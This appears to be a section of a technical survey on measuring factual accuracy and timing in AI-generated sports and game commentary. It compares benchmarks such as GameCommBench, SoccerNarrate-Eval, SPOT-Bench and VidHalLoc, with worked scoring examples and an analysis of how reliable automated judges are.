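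People agree less about words than about figures. In the 2020 test, all three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors but only 29 of the 80 word errors. So it makes sense to show an exaggerated phrase and its clip to several people who know the sport, and to count an error only if most of them think the phrase would mislead a listener. The report should also list results for exaggeration separately, so that a dispute about a word like "rocket" doesn't affect the score for goals.

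The setting also matters. If a camera alert says "a suspicious man is at the door", someone might call the police because of an opinion. An evaluator might accept "a man is at the door" as a claim and treat the word "suspicious" as a fault in itself.

### Different evidence for different claims

*From Multimodal Perception to Strategic Reasoning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts game commentary into three types. Descriptive commentary reports what is happening, analytical commentary explains or evaluates it, and background commentary adds history and statistics. In the worked passage, claims 1 to 5 are descriptive, claim 6 is background and claim 7 is analytical.

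Video can show whether Lind scored, but not how many goals he had before the match. Tiredness is even harder to check, since even good running data may leave room for argument. In *TennisExpert*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a collection of tennis commentary and divided the checking by kind of claim. A program compared players' names, scores and shot types with match data. Experts then reviewed the facts and tactics in a sample of 2,000 comments and accepted more than 95%.

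The team that proposed the three types of commentary later built a benchmark around them, *GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It covers chess, Go, soccer, basketball and the video game League of Legends, with 5,016 turns from the board games and 13,337 video clips from the other three. A language model divides each commentary into short units, labels each unit by type and sends it to one of three branches.

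**Descriptive claims.** One language model lists the events in the human commentary, with help from event labels or game data. Another lists the events in the AI commentary, and a third matches the two lists. The branch produces two scores:

- Correctness = AI-reported events with a match in the reference / all AI-reported events
- Completeness = reference events with a match in the AI commentary / all reference events

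These are precision and recall under other names.

**Analytical claims.** A language model turns the analysis into a graph, in which each point is a step of reasoning and each link is a relation such as cause or contrast. A judge then decides which steps and links hold:

- Analytical faithfulness = (supported steps + supported links) / (all steps + all links)

The sentence "City are tiring, so they're defending deeper, and that gives Lind room to shoot" has three steps and two links. Suppose the judge accepts that City are defending deeper, that Lind has room, and that one led to the other, but finds no support for tiredness. The link from tiredness to deeper defending then fails automatically, because both steps it connects must be supported. Two of the three steps and one of the two links are supported, so the score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. Another score, reasoning depth, measures the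 longest supported chain relative to the longest from any tested model for the same moment.

**Background claims.** A search finds evidence for each claim in a prepared knowledge base about the teams, players and match:

- Background factuality = claims judged true / all claims judged

A claim with no evidence in the knowledge base counts as false. Lind's season total would count as false if the knowledge base had no goal statistics, even if it was right. The branch also scores relevance, the share of background claims that relate to the rest of the commentary.

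The branch a statement is assigned to can affect the scores. The instructions class "What a goal!" as analytical because it expresses a judgement. If a system mentions a goal only in this way, the descriptive branch may record an omission, and an invented goal would not count against the correctness score. Extracting the implied claim that a goal was scored, as in the worked passage, would avoid both problems.

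### What GameCommBench found

Zheng and colleagues tested six models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.6V | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | InternVL3.5-38B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.281 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Completeness | 0.610 | 0.533 | 0.282 | 0.467 | 0.499 | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| Analytical faithfulness | 0.439 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.258 | 0.124 | 0.246 |
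| Reasoning depth | 0.318 | 0.196 | 0.185 | 0.197 | 0.171 | 0.114 | 0.196 |
| Background factuality | 0.655 | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.671 | 0.691 | 0.734 | 0.683 |
| Background relevance | 0.922 | 0.911 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.903 |

The completeness scores of GLM-4.6V and InternVL3.5-38B are probably swapped. Elsewhere in the paper GLM-4.6V scores 0.520 on four of the five games, which is too high for an overall score of 0.282. The swap wouldn't change the average.

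Newer models now exist, so the scores don't represent the best current systems. The benchmark also doesn't test for premature claims, because the models received finished clips.

The reference comes from human commentary, so a model loses correctness points for reporting real events that the commentators ignored. An average correctness of 0.227 therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the reported events were false. Average completeness was about twice average correctness, which suggests that the models reported roughly twice as many events as the reference listed. Some of the extra events were probably real and others invented, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

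Human commentators scored 0.78 for analytical faithfulness, while the models averaged 0.246. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the judge is instructed to rely mainly on a list of reference events drawn largely from the same human commentary. Commentators naturally analyse the events they chose to mention, while a model may analyse something else. A list of fouls and goals also offers little support for a claim like "this City defence is tiring", even if it is obvious on the video. The gap is still large enough to suggest a real weakness in the models. Human commentators scored only 0.28 for reasoning depth, below GPT-5.4's 0.318, so good analysis doesn't require long chains of reasoning.

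Correctness and completeness were much lower for the sports and League of Legends than for chess and Go, where the models received the exact position as text. League of Legends scores were lower even though the models received game data as well as video. Excluding League of Legends from the five games raised correctness for all three open models, for example from 0.217 to 0.252 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

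Larger models were better informed but no more accurate about events. Zheng and colleagues compared each open model with a smaller version on the board games and sports:

| Model family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Correctness, small → large | Analytical faithfulness, small → large | Background factuality, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8 → 32 | 0.260 → 0.252 | 0.111 → 0.169 | 0.566 → 0.647 |
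| InternVL3.5 | 8 → 38 | 0.216 → 0.229 | 0.137 → 0.148 | 0.580 → 0.704 |
| GLM-4.6V | 9 → 106 | 0.257 → 0.247 | 0.160 → 0.227 | 0.511 → 0.639 |

A larger model may have memorized more facts about teams and players, which would help with background claims but not with visually identifying who committed a foul.

Some models' analysis improved when they reasoned more before answering. In the main test, reasoning was off or kept to a minimum. On a quarter of the board-game turns, the maximum reasoning setting raised Gemini's analytical faithfulness from 0.206 to 0.532 and GPT-5.4's from 0.250 to 0.364, while Claude's barely changed. A live system that has to finish each turn within a second may not have time to use that setting.

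## Matching claims to events in time

The claim "It's a goal!" can be false at one moment and true two seconds later, so an evaluator of live narration has to match each claim to the reference by time as well as by content.

Few published evaluations match claims to events in time. Most compare the wording with a human transcript, or have a language model give an overall score or choose the better of two commentaries. *BoxComm* (2026), a benchmark for boxing commentary, points out that existing evaluations also work clip by clip or at preset times. A system tested that way can invent events between the clips without losing points.

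### Why common scores miss false claims

Word-overlap scores are higher when commentary uses the same words as a human-written reference. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output also appear in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives more weight to distinctive ones.

None of these scores depends on whether a statement is true. Suppose a human commentator says "Lind shoots and the ball goes just wide". One system says "Lind shoots and the ball goes just in", and another says "The striker misses the target". The first statement gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.88 because it shares seven of its eight words with the human's, even though it reports a goal that didn't happen. The second statement gets 0.15, even though it is correct.

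Researchers know about this weakness. *Real-Time Generation of Game Video Commentary with Multimodal LLMs* reports ROUGE-L scores of at most 12.1 out of 100 for English commentary on racing games, and says one likely reason is that even correct commentaries vary widely in wording. Liu and colleagues used four overlap scores for tennis commentary but acknowledged that such scores don't fully capture factual accuracy. The scores are still common. For commentary systems, *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (2026) lists results in CIDEr, ROUGE-L, win rates and several other measures, none of which counts true and false claims.

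Overall marks mix accuracy with other qualities. Liu and colleagues also had a language model mark tennis commentary out of 100, with 20 points each for accuracy, coherence, excitement, professionalism and pacing. In principle, a commentary with every fact wrong could still score 80.

*SCBench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring sports commentary on key events, technical detail, background, tactics, the match situation and emotion. Jia and colleagues used a version of this on soccer clips, scoring each clip on only one to three of the six criteria. GPT-4o compares the output with human commentary and gives 0 to 10 points for each criterion used. An invented goal may therefore lower the score only a little in a clip chosen for its emotion. SoccerNarrate averaged 2.38 points, and StreamingVLM, the live-captioning model whose memory design it borrowed, averaged 1.46. These averages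 don't measure how many events each model got wrong.

In a pairwise test, a judge model reads two commentaries and picks the better one. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Yan and colleagues report win rates against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LiveCC* (2025) also uses a language-model judge and reports that its small commentary model, trained on transcribed speech, could beat a model about ten times its size.

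Jia and colleagues tested whether such a judge can detect commentary that describes the wrong event. They took 1,100 passages of play, each centred on a labelled event, and paired StreamingVLM's commentary on each passage with its commentary on another. For example, a description of a goal might be paired with one of a yellow card. Both texts came from the same model, so they were similar in style and length. The judge also received the human commentary as a guide.

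| Competing text | Right passage wins when listed first | Right passage wins when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary on a different type of event | 78.0% | 29.0% | 53.5% |
| Generic talk with no event | 68.0% | 23.0% | 45.5% |

Averaged over both orders, the judge did little better than chance against the wrong event and slightly worse than chance against generic talk. These averages may understate the judge's ability, because StreamingVLM misses most events and its commentary on the right passage may often have failed to name the event. But the texts were identical in both orders, so the drop from 78% to 29% must come from the order alone.

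Win rates also depend heavily on the test material. SoccerNarrate beat StreamingVLM in 78.5% of comparisons on 7,851 segments from 45 matches, but in only 50.2% on 110 segments from four matches.

### How SoccerNarrate-Eval works

Jia and colleagues built SoccerNarrate-Eval to test claims about events directly. It covers 45 full matches and uses SoccerNet's labels as the reference. It leaves out kick-offs, throw-ins and clearances because they are routine and commentators rarely mention them, so 14 event types remain. The scoring has five steps:

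1. The system narrates the whole match, and the evaluator saves its words with the second at which each one appeared.
2. A program cuts this text into 30-second windows. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so each window overlaps the next by half.
3. A language model, Qwen3-235B, reads each window and lists the event types that the text states or strongly implies. It receives only the text, and its instructions are to leave out anything ambiguous.
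4. Each event type on the list becomes one mention. The mention has no exact time, only the start and end of its window.
5. A program pairs mentions with labelled events of the same type. The event must fall inside the window or within 15 seconds of it. Each mention can have only one event and each event only one mention, and the program pairs the closest ones first.

Three formulas turn the pairs into scores:

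- Precision = matched mentions / all mentions
- Recall = matched events / all labelled events
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

Pairing the closest mentions and events first can miss a match. Suppose mention A could go with either of two fouls, while mention B could go only with the first. If A and the first foul are the closest pair, the program matches them and leaves B without a partner. Pairing A with the second foul and B with the first would have given two matches. An evaluator could instead use a standard matching algorithm that finds the largest possible number of pairs.

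The method also ignores names, numbers and scores, so a goal credited to the wrong player still counts as correct.

### Scoring a short passage

In the invented passage about Varga and Lind, the commentary reports a foul, a red card, a free kick and a goal, then praises the free kick again. Suppose the official log lists a foul, a yellow card, a free kick and a shot off target. Suppose also that the language model detects each event in one window, except the free kick, which it detects in two.

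| Mention | Event in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foul | Foul | Match |
| Red card | Yellow card | Wrong type |
| Free kick | Free kick | Match |
| Goal | Shot off target | Wrong type |
| Free kick again | None left to match | Repeat |

Two of the five mentions match, so precision is 2/5 = 0.40. They account for two of the four logged events, so recall is 2/4 = 0.50. F1 is (2 × 0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 + 0.50) = 0.44.

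In practice, the overlap between windows would probably produce more repeats. Nearly every second of commentary falls in two windows, so one short remark usually produces two mentions, and the published method has no step that merges them. If two windows contained the whole passage, there would be eight mentions but still only two matches, and precision would drop to 0.25 for the same commentary. Precision drops most for events that happen only a few times in a match, such as goals, because the second mention has no other event to match.

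The score also weights all errors equally. Calling a miss a goal lowers it exactly as much as mentioning a real free kick twice. A second system that reported the foul and the free kick correctly, then repeated itself three times, would have said nothing false but would also have a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.44.

Weights can distinguish these two systems. An evaluator might give a weight of 5 to goals, penalties and red cards, 2 to yellow cards and substitutions, 1 to other events, and 0 to repeats of a true claim. Weighted precision is the total weight of the matched mentions divided by the total weight of all mentions. The first system scores 2/12 = 0.17, because the false red card and false goal add 10 to the denominator. The second scores 2/2 = 1.00. Weighted recall is 2/5 = 0.40 for both, since both missed the yellow card and the shot.

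These weights are only an example, and people will disagree about them, so the evaluator should choose them before seeing any results and publish the unweighted counts too. The weights can also depend on the type of mistake, so that calling a shot on target "off target" is penalized less than calling it a goal. Reporting the number of false goals and cards per match also helps, because a broadcaster can understand it without knowing the formula.

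### What the tested systems scored

Jia and colleagues ran the full test on offline and streaming models. The offline models were SoccerChat, a soccer model, and Qwen3.5, a general video-language model. They received complete 30-second clips, so they could see how a play ended before describing it. The streaming models had to narrate as the video arrived.

| System | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
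|---|---|---|---|
| SoccerNarrate | 61.3 | 48.8 | 54.4 |
| SoccerChat | 63.5 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 52.9 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| StreamingVLM, with extra soccer training | 30.3 | 42.3 | 35.3 |
| StreamingVLM | 29.4 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| LiveCC, with extra soccer training | 6.4 | 34.0 | 10.7 |
| LiveCC | 2.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |

LiveCC did well with a language-model judge but named only 2.4% of the soccer events correctly and on time, which shows how little a preference test can reveal about event claims. The model may have described some of the other events without naming them, which earns no credit under this method.

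StreamingVLM's main weakness was recall. When it did name an event, its precision was only about eight points below SoccerNarrate's.

Part of SoccerNarrate's lead comes from training for this kind of test. Its last training stage used about 15,000 pairs of human comments, chosen with SoccerNet's labels. In each pair, the preferred comment described the event on screen and the rejected one described a different type of event from the same match. This stage raised F1 from 35.3 to 54.4. The test used different matches from training but the same event types, and Qwen3-235B both filtered the training comments and detected the mentions in the test. SoccerNarrate also came first on a subset of 11 matches when two other models detected the mentions.

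The results for single event types show more clearly what changed:

| Event | SoccerNarrate recall (%) | SoccerNarrate precision (%) | StreamingVLM recall (%) | StreamingVLM precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 96.8 | 31.4 | 80.8 | 23.4 |
| Yellow card | 97.8 | 41.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Foul | 87.2 | 51.0 | 39.5 | 48.4 |
| Offside | 30.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Penalty | 31.6 | 9.5 | 21.1 | 5.4 |
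| Ball out of play | 47.3 | 82.5 | 19.8 | 72.2 |

SoccerNarrate reported almost every goal, but fewer than a third of its goal mentions matched one. An unmatched mention can still refer to a real goal if it describes a replay, recalls an earlier goal or mentions the same goal again in a second window. The score counts these the same as mentions of goals that never happened. Human commentators scored even lower on this matching measure, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of SoccerNarrate's goals were invented.

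For yellow cards, the system with the higher F1 also made more unmatched claims. For every 100 real yellow cards, StreamingVLM found 54 and made about 46 unmatched mentions, giving an F1 of 54.1. SoccerNarrate found 98 and made about 138 unmatched mentions, giving an F1 of 58.3. A broadcaster worried mainly about false cards might prefer StreamingVLM, at least until someone had checked how many of the extra mentions were repeats.

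### Were the errors near misses?

Of SoccerNarrate's unmatched mentions, 78% were near a real event of another type, 18% had no event nearby and 4% were late. Jia and colleagues see many of the 78% as near misses, not inventions.

Events are so frequent in soccer that an error will often be near one by chance. The published precision, recall and error counts imply about 6,800 labelled events in the 45 matches, or roughly one every 36 seconds. If events were spread at random, about 80% of all moments would be within 30 seconds of one, which is close to the 78% found for SoccerNarrate's errors. Real events come in clusters, which makes the chance figure somewhat lower, but the 78% is still weak evidence that the model was reacting to the nearby event.

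The evaluator could shift every unmatched mention by several minutes and count again how many fall near an event. If the share hardly changed, most of the original closeness would be coincidence.

The published list of typical confusions, such as mistaking fouls for free kicks, only partly supports the near-miss explanation. The listed confusions account for 714 of the 3,393 errors near an event, or 21%. The true share may be higher because the list contains only representative pairs.

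These figures may also understate how well the model did. The three error categories cover all 4,352 unmatched mentions, and none is for repeats. A second mention of a real goal must therefore be counted as an error, probably as "wrong type" if a shot or a kick-off was close by.

Jia and colleagues attribute 58.9% of the missed events to the model naming another event around the same time, 28.5% to it talking about players without naming the event, and 12.7% to late mentions. This explanation has the same weakness, because with an event every 36 seconds, the model will often name another event around the same time by chance.

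### How the settings change the score

Jia and colleagues repeated the test on 11 English Premier League matches with different settings. The table gives F1 for the same three sets of commentary. The first four rows use 30-second windows, and the last four use a 15-second tolerance.

| Setting | SoccerNarrate | SoccerChat | StreamingVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0 seconds | 44.8 | 40.6 | 27.4 |
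| Tolerance of 15 seconds | 53.0 | 48.9 | 34.2 |
| Tolerance of 30 seconds | 58.1 | 55.1 | 39.0 |
| Tolerance of 60 seconds | 65.2 | 61.9 | 47.7 |
| Window of 5 seconds | 15.1 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Window of 15 seconds | 36.4 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Window of 30 seconds | 53.0 | 48.9 | 34.2 |
| Window of 45 seconds | 64.3 | 59.7 | 40.5 |

SoccerNarrate's F1 ranges from 15.1 to 65.2 for the same commentary. Window length has the larger effect, mainly through precision, which rises from 8.4% with 5-second windows to 65.2% with 45-second windows. Longer windows merge repeated mentions of the same event. If a commentator talks about one foul for 20 seconds, about eight of the 5-second windows may mention it, but only one of those mentions can match.

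A wider tolerance raises both precision and recall because it matches late remarks to the events they describe, but it also matches more claims to events by chance. A 30-second window with 15 seconds of tolerance on each side covers a minute, and the ball goes out of play roughly every 90 seconds. A claim that the ball had gone out, made at a random time, would therefore have about an even chance of matching a real case.

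SoccerNarrate came first at every setting, which supports the main comparison. Second place was less stable, with StreamingVLM ahead of SoccerChat for 5-second windows but almost 15 points behind for 30-second windows. F1 was still rising at 45 seconds, so the results don't show a natural window length. Two published scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same window, step and tolerance. A report should give results for several settings.

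### Scoring timing separately

A single F1 score doesn't show whether a system names the wrong events or names the right ones at the wrong time, so some researchers measure timing separately. *Real-Time Generation of Game Video Commentary with Multimodal LLMs* compares a system with a human commentator second by second and counts agreement whenever both speak or both pause. This measures only whether the system's rhythm matches the human's, so a system that spoke exactly when the human did would get a perfect score even if it invented every event.

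Measuring answers without timing can be just as misleading. *Em-Garde* (Zheng, Ding et al., 2026) examines a benchmark that asks a model at several fixed moments whether it has seen enough to answer a question. In one example, a model called StreamForest said "yes" all five times and was right three times, for an accuracy of 60%. But a model is supposed to reply when its answer changes from "no" to "yes", and StreamForest's answer never changed. When the paper counted only replies within two seconds of the correct time, StreamForest's precision and recall on this type of task were both 2.08%.

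In *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video*, Chatterjee, Pang and colleagues (2026) combined timing and content in one score while keeping the timing part visible. Their benchmark, SPOT-Bench, has 940 videos and includes tasks such as signalling when someone starts an action, answering a question once the evidence appears, and warning a blind person about an obstacle.

The team asked people when they would expect a reply and used the spread of their answers to set an acceptable interval for each task. Its width ranges from half a second either side of the expected moment for warnings to 2.5 seconds either side for answers to questions. A correct reply inside the interval gets a timing credit of 1. Outside it, the credit falls along a bell curve that is twice as wide on the early side. For starts and ends of actions, a reply gets about 0.80 if it is one second too early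 and about 0.40 if it is one second too late.

A reply with the wrong content gets no credit, however good its timing, and counts as a false response. So does a reply when none was due. The formulas resemble the usual ones, but the top line is the sum of the timing credits:

- Precision = total timing credit / (expected replies given + false responses)
- Recall = total timing credit / (expected replies given + expected replies missed)

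Suppose a video calls for four responses. A model gives three of them, which earn credits of 1, 1 and 0.4, and also gives five false responses. Precision is 2.4/8 = 0.30, recall is 2.4/4 = 0.60, and the combined score, Timeliness-F1, is 0.40.

StreamingVLM's results show why scoring should penalize false responses. On the question-answering task, it scored 31.6 out of 100 for timing alone but only 0.9 for Timeliness-F1, because it kept responding when no reply was due. Its average over all six tasks was 1.5, the lowest of any system. The test disadvantages a model trained for continuous commentary, since about 60% of the video time calls for no reply, but a system built for alerts would have to pass it.

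Chatterjee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL, a general video-language model, more context by showing it 16 frames at a time instead of one. Its timing score for the starts and ends of actions rose from 34.6 to 42.5, but its Timeliness-F1 fell from 11.8 to 9.2 because the event stayed in view for longer and the model reported it repeatedly.

Two features of the method need changing for live narration. First, the published scores accept up to five correct replies for each expected one and keep the best timing credit, so a commentator who shouted "It's in!" slightly too early and again on time would still get full credit. Setting the limit to one reply prevents this. Second, the method measures time in the video and ignores how long the model takes to produce words. For a live audience, the evaluator should add that delay.

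### Premature and late claims

Chatterjee and colleagues penalise lateness more than earliness because their benchmark tests assistants, and a warning about a hot stove is useful only before the person touches it. A benchmark for narration should penalise earliness more, since a report of a goal is false until the ball has crossed the line.

A symmetric tolerance also lets premature claims match, and in SoccerNarrate-Eval they can be early by much more than the 15-second tolerance. SoccerNarrate-Eval gives each mention the time of its whole window, so a claim at the start of the window can match an event up to 15 seconds after the window ends. Depending on where the claim falls, it can be 30 to 45 seconds early and still match. Even with zero tolerance, it can be up to 30 seconds early.

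Suppose a goal is scored at 34:10. The table shows how three methods would treat the words "It's a goal!" spoken at different times, taking each case separately. The timeliness column uses the settings for starts and ends of actions. The method in the last column allows a claim up to 10 seconds after the event and none before it.

| Time of the claim | SoccerNarrate-Eval | Timeliness credit | One-sided rule |
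|---|---|---|---|
| 33:40 | Match | About 0 | Premature |
| 34:08 | Match | 0.80 | Premature |
| 34:12 | Match | 0.40 | Match |
| 34:40 | Match | About 0 | Late |

Only the one-sided rule accepts the claim at 34:12 and rejects the one at 34:08. Zheng and colleagues used a similar rule to train Em-Garde. A response earned a reward only if it came within four seconds after the start of an event, and any other response counted as false. If a model made as many false responses as there were events, its reward was halved.

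For narration, the rule can be written as follows, where *u* is the time of the claim and *t* the time of the event:

- Match if −*e* ≤ *u* − *t* ≤ *L*
- Premature if *u* − *t* < −*e*
- Late if *u* − *t* > *L*

The allowance *e* covers errors in the reference times. It should be about one second if the labels are accurate to about a second, and it can be smaller if the reference was made frame by frame. With an allowance of one second, the claim at 34:08 would still be premature for the goal at 34:10. The limit *L* is the longest acceptable delay. Four seconds may be too strict for commentary, because a clear mention often takes several seconds to say. An evaluator could measure how long human commentators take to report each type of event and set *L* to cover most of those delays.

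The rule needs exact times for both the claim and the event. The time of a claim should be when the audience hears or reads the word that completes it, not the start of the sentence or of a 30-second window. The time of the event should be the first moment that supports the claim, so a claim of a red card is premature until the referee shows the card, even if the foul made one likely.

An evaluator should count "It's in!" as a goal claim, but not "He must score!", which is a prediction. If the system says "It's in!" both before and after the goal, the evaluator can match the second claim to the goal and still count the first as an error. Recording how early each premature claim came would help developers distinguish a half-second misjudgement from a guess made before the shot.

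A late claim can still be true. "Lind scored a minute ago" is faithful but too late for live news, so it should lower the score for timeliness, not precision. "Lind scores!" a minute after the goal is unfaithful, because listeners would think another goal has just gone in.

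## Choosing and checking the judge

Precision and recall both depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a claim is supported. A narrator's scores will be too high if the judge accepts false claims and too low if it rejects true ones. An evaluator has to pick a judge that suits the claims and then measure how often it is wrong.

### The available judges

A person watching the video can judge almost any claim, but people are slow. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), 21 annotators needed ten days to correct 1,154 AI captions of short clips. People also miss errors in text that reads well as a whole. Each annotator judged a model's description of a clip both as a single paragraph and in short time windows. They recorded camera errors, such as mistaking a camera pan for movement by the subject, on 2.7% of captions in paragraph form and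 12.8% in windows. Part of this gap arose because only the windows had a field for camera behaviour, but annotators also recorded every other kind of error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often in the windows. Giving people one claim at a time, with a short clip, is therefore safer.

A language model can instead compare the narration with a written reference at little cost. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. SoccerNarrate-Eval cuts a 90-minute match into about 360 overlapping windows. If each window has roughly 300 tokens, the input for a whole match would cost about $0.27 at GPT-5.4's price of $2.50 per million.

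This kind of judge inherits any gaps in the reference, and the wording of the question can also cause errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that looked for any statement incompatible with the facts. When one AI agent reported another agent's mistake, the judge counted the report as a hallucination. Three capable judges repeated the error under the same scoring, so a better model would not have fixed it. In soccer, "Lind thinks he's scored, but the flag is up" mentions a goal without claiming one, so the evaluator should ask the judge what the narrator asserts.

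A video-language model can watch the clip, so it needs no reference. It costs more to run than a text judge because it also processes the frames, and the cost varies widely between models. The six models that Khedia and colleagues tested differed by a factor of 12 in input tokens per second of video. These judges tend to be weakest on actions and the order of events, which make up much of live narration.

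The last option is a hallucination detector, a program built to score how well a text fits a video. PAC-S and EMScore convert pictures and words into lists of numbers and measure their similarity, which takes only a small model. Owl-Con is a video-language model trained to decide whether a video supports a sentence. FIFA splits a text into facts and checks each one, using a 72-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o, so it isn't especially cheap to run. All four often fail to distinguish a true sentence from a false one that differs by a single detail.

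### VidHalLoc: testing the automatic judges

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) introduces VidHalLoc, a benchmark for testing such judges. It has 2,000 adversarial samples from 1,090 videos, each pairing a true statement with a false one that differs in one detail. In one example, a group of people is riding horses through shallow water, and the false statement has them leading the horses. Only three of the fifteen methods tested got both statements right.

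A method judges each statement without seeing the other. It gets a sample right only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one, and its overall accuracy is the share of samples it gets right. A method that accepts every statement or rejects every statement therefore scores 0%. Tossing a coin for each statement would score 25% on average.

Chen and colleagues scored the methods on 800 of the samples, 100 for each of eight kinds of error. The video agents in the table use a language model to search the video for evidence.

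| Method | Type | True statements accepted (%) | False statements rejected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General model | 98.25 | 84.63 | 83.63 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | General model | 95.50 | 84.50 | 81.00 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 83.63 | 92.75 | 79.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | General model | 87.88 | 83.38 | 73.00 |
| Deep Video Discovery | Video agent | 88.38 | 81.00 | 71.50 |
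| InternVL3.5 | General model | 90.88 | 72.13 | 64.88 |
| Gemma-4-it | General model | 55.88 | 94.88 | 52.63 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | General model | 98.13 | 48.00 | 46.75 |
| VideoHV-Agent | Video agent | 80.75 | 53.13 | 39.75 |
| FIFA | Detector | 44.25 | 88.88 | 34.63 |
| Owl-Con | Detector | 67.50 | 59.25 | 33.13 |
| VideoAgent | Video agent | 36.63 | 89.75 | 31.50 |
| PAC-S | Detector | 47.75 | 56.88 | 7.25 |
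| EMScore | Detector | 66.63 | 37.13 | 6.50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | General model | 72.38 | 25.63 | 2.13 |

The best of the four dedicated detectors, FIFA, reached only 34.63%. PAC-S and EMScore did much worse than chance because changing one detail barely alters their similarity scores, so both statements in a pair usually fell on the same side of the cut-off and got the same verdict. EMScore gave the true statement the higher score in 61.75% of pairs, but that is little help with live narration, where a false claim has no matching true statement to compare it with.

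The best general models did far better, and newer ones now exist, so 83.63% understates what current technology can do. Accuracy still depended on the kind of claim. Averaged over all fifteen methods, overall accuracy was 54.51% for claims about objects, counts, attributes and positions, but 34.98% for claims about actions, event order and camera changes. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy was 26.6 points lower on the second group. On event order alone, FIFA scored 21% and PAC-S scored zero.

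VidHalLoc's clips average about 50 seconds, and each false statement contains one deliberate error, so the benchmark is tidier than real output. Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch clips and list the defects in each caption, then checked whether captions that people accepted had fewer defects than those they rejected. The AUC was 0.558, meaning that a randomly chosen accepted caption would have fewer defects than a randomly chosen rejected one about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. The comparison was a little unfair, because the model counted defects in the whole output while the human verdict covered only the summary paragraph. Still, the result is a reason to ask a judge about individual claims rather than rely on a total defect count.

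### How the score depends on the judge

Jia and colleagues scored the same commentary on 11 matches with three different judges. The rest of the method stayed the same.

| System | Overall F1 with Qwen3-235B | With GPT-5.4-Mini | With Gemini-3.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoccerNarrate | 53.0 | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| SoccerChat | 48.9 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 37.4 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| StreamingVLM | 34.2 | 29.6 | 25.7 |

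SoccerNarrate came first and SoccerChat second with every judge, but SoccerNarrate's score fell by about ten points when the judge changed. Qwen3.5 took third place from StreamingVLM only when the judge was Qwen3-235B, a model from its own family. Qwen3-235B may simply score vague wording more leniently, rather than favour its own family, since SoccerChat lost nearly as many points as Qwen3.5 under GPT-5.4-Mini.

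*CapProbe* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark in which a judge answers multiple-choice questions about an image from its caption alone. Three judges ranked three caption models in the same order, but their scores varied substantially because some judges were more generous. Judges that rarely chose the option for refusing to answer tended to give higher scores, since a guess is sometimes right even when the caption lacks the answer.

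Rankings can be less stable than this. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the judge of analytical claims in GameCommBench, the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. With six models, swapping first and third place would lower the correlation that far. Scores from different judges are not comparable, and a small lead needs confirmation from a second judge.

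### What agreement with people shows

The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its decisions with human ones. For GameCommBench, Zheng and colleagues checked more than 3,700 intermediate decisions. The language models agreed with people on 91% of decisions when extracting events, 95% when matching events to the reference, and 81% when verifying links in the reasoning.

If the extraction and matching errors were independent, both steps would be right about 86% of the time (0.91 × 0.95). The 81% for reasoning is a bigger concern. If the judge were equally likely to err on sound and unsound links, it would accept about 19% of the links from a model whose reasoning was entirely wrong, which is large compared with the average analytical faithfulness score of 0.246.

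Agreement also depends on the type of event. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B agreed with people on 94.7% of 1,200 judgments about model-written commentary. In a separate check with 50 passages for each type of event, agreement averaged 90.4%, with 100% for goals and penalties, 76% for the ball going out of play, and 66% for indirect free kicks, which commentators often describe without naming. Both checks tested only whether the judge understood the words, not whether the events took place.

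Percentage agreement is especially misleading when errors are rare. If 95% of claims are true, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 95% of the time, but it will catch no errors and its kappa will be zero. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human preferences between chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Results on one task also transferred poorly to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and 20th on a second, so a judge's reputation can't replace a test on the actual narration.

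### Why repeatable scores are not enough

Zheng and colleagues also ran their whole evaluation three times, and every score varied by less than 3.5% of its average. This shows that rerunning the test would give much the same result, but a judge can repeat the same mistake every time, for example by always preferring the first of two answers.

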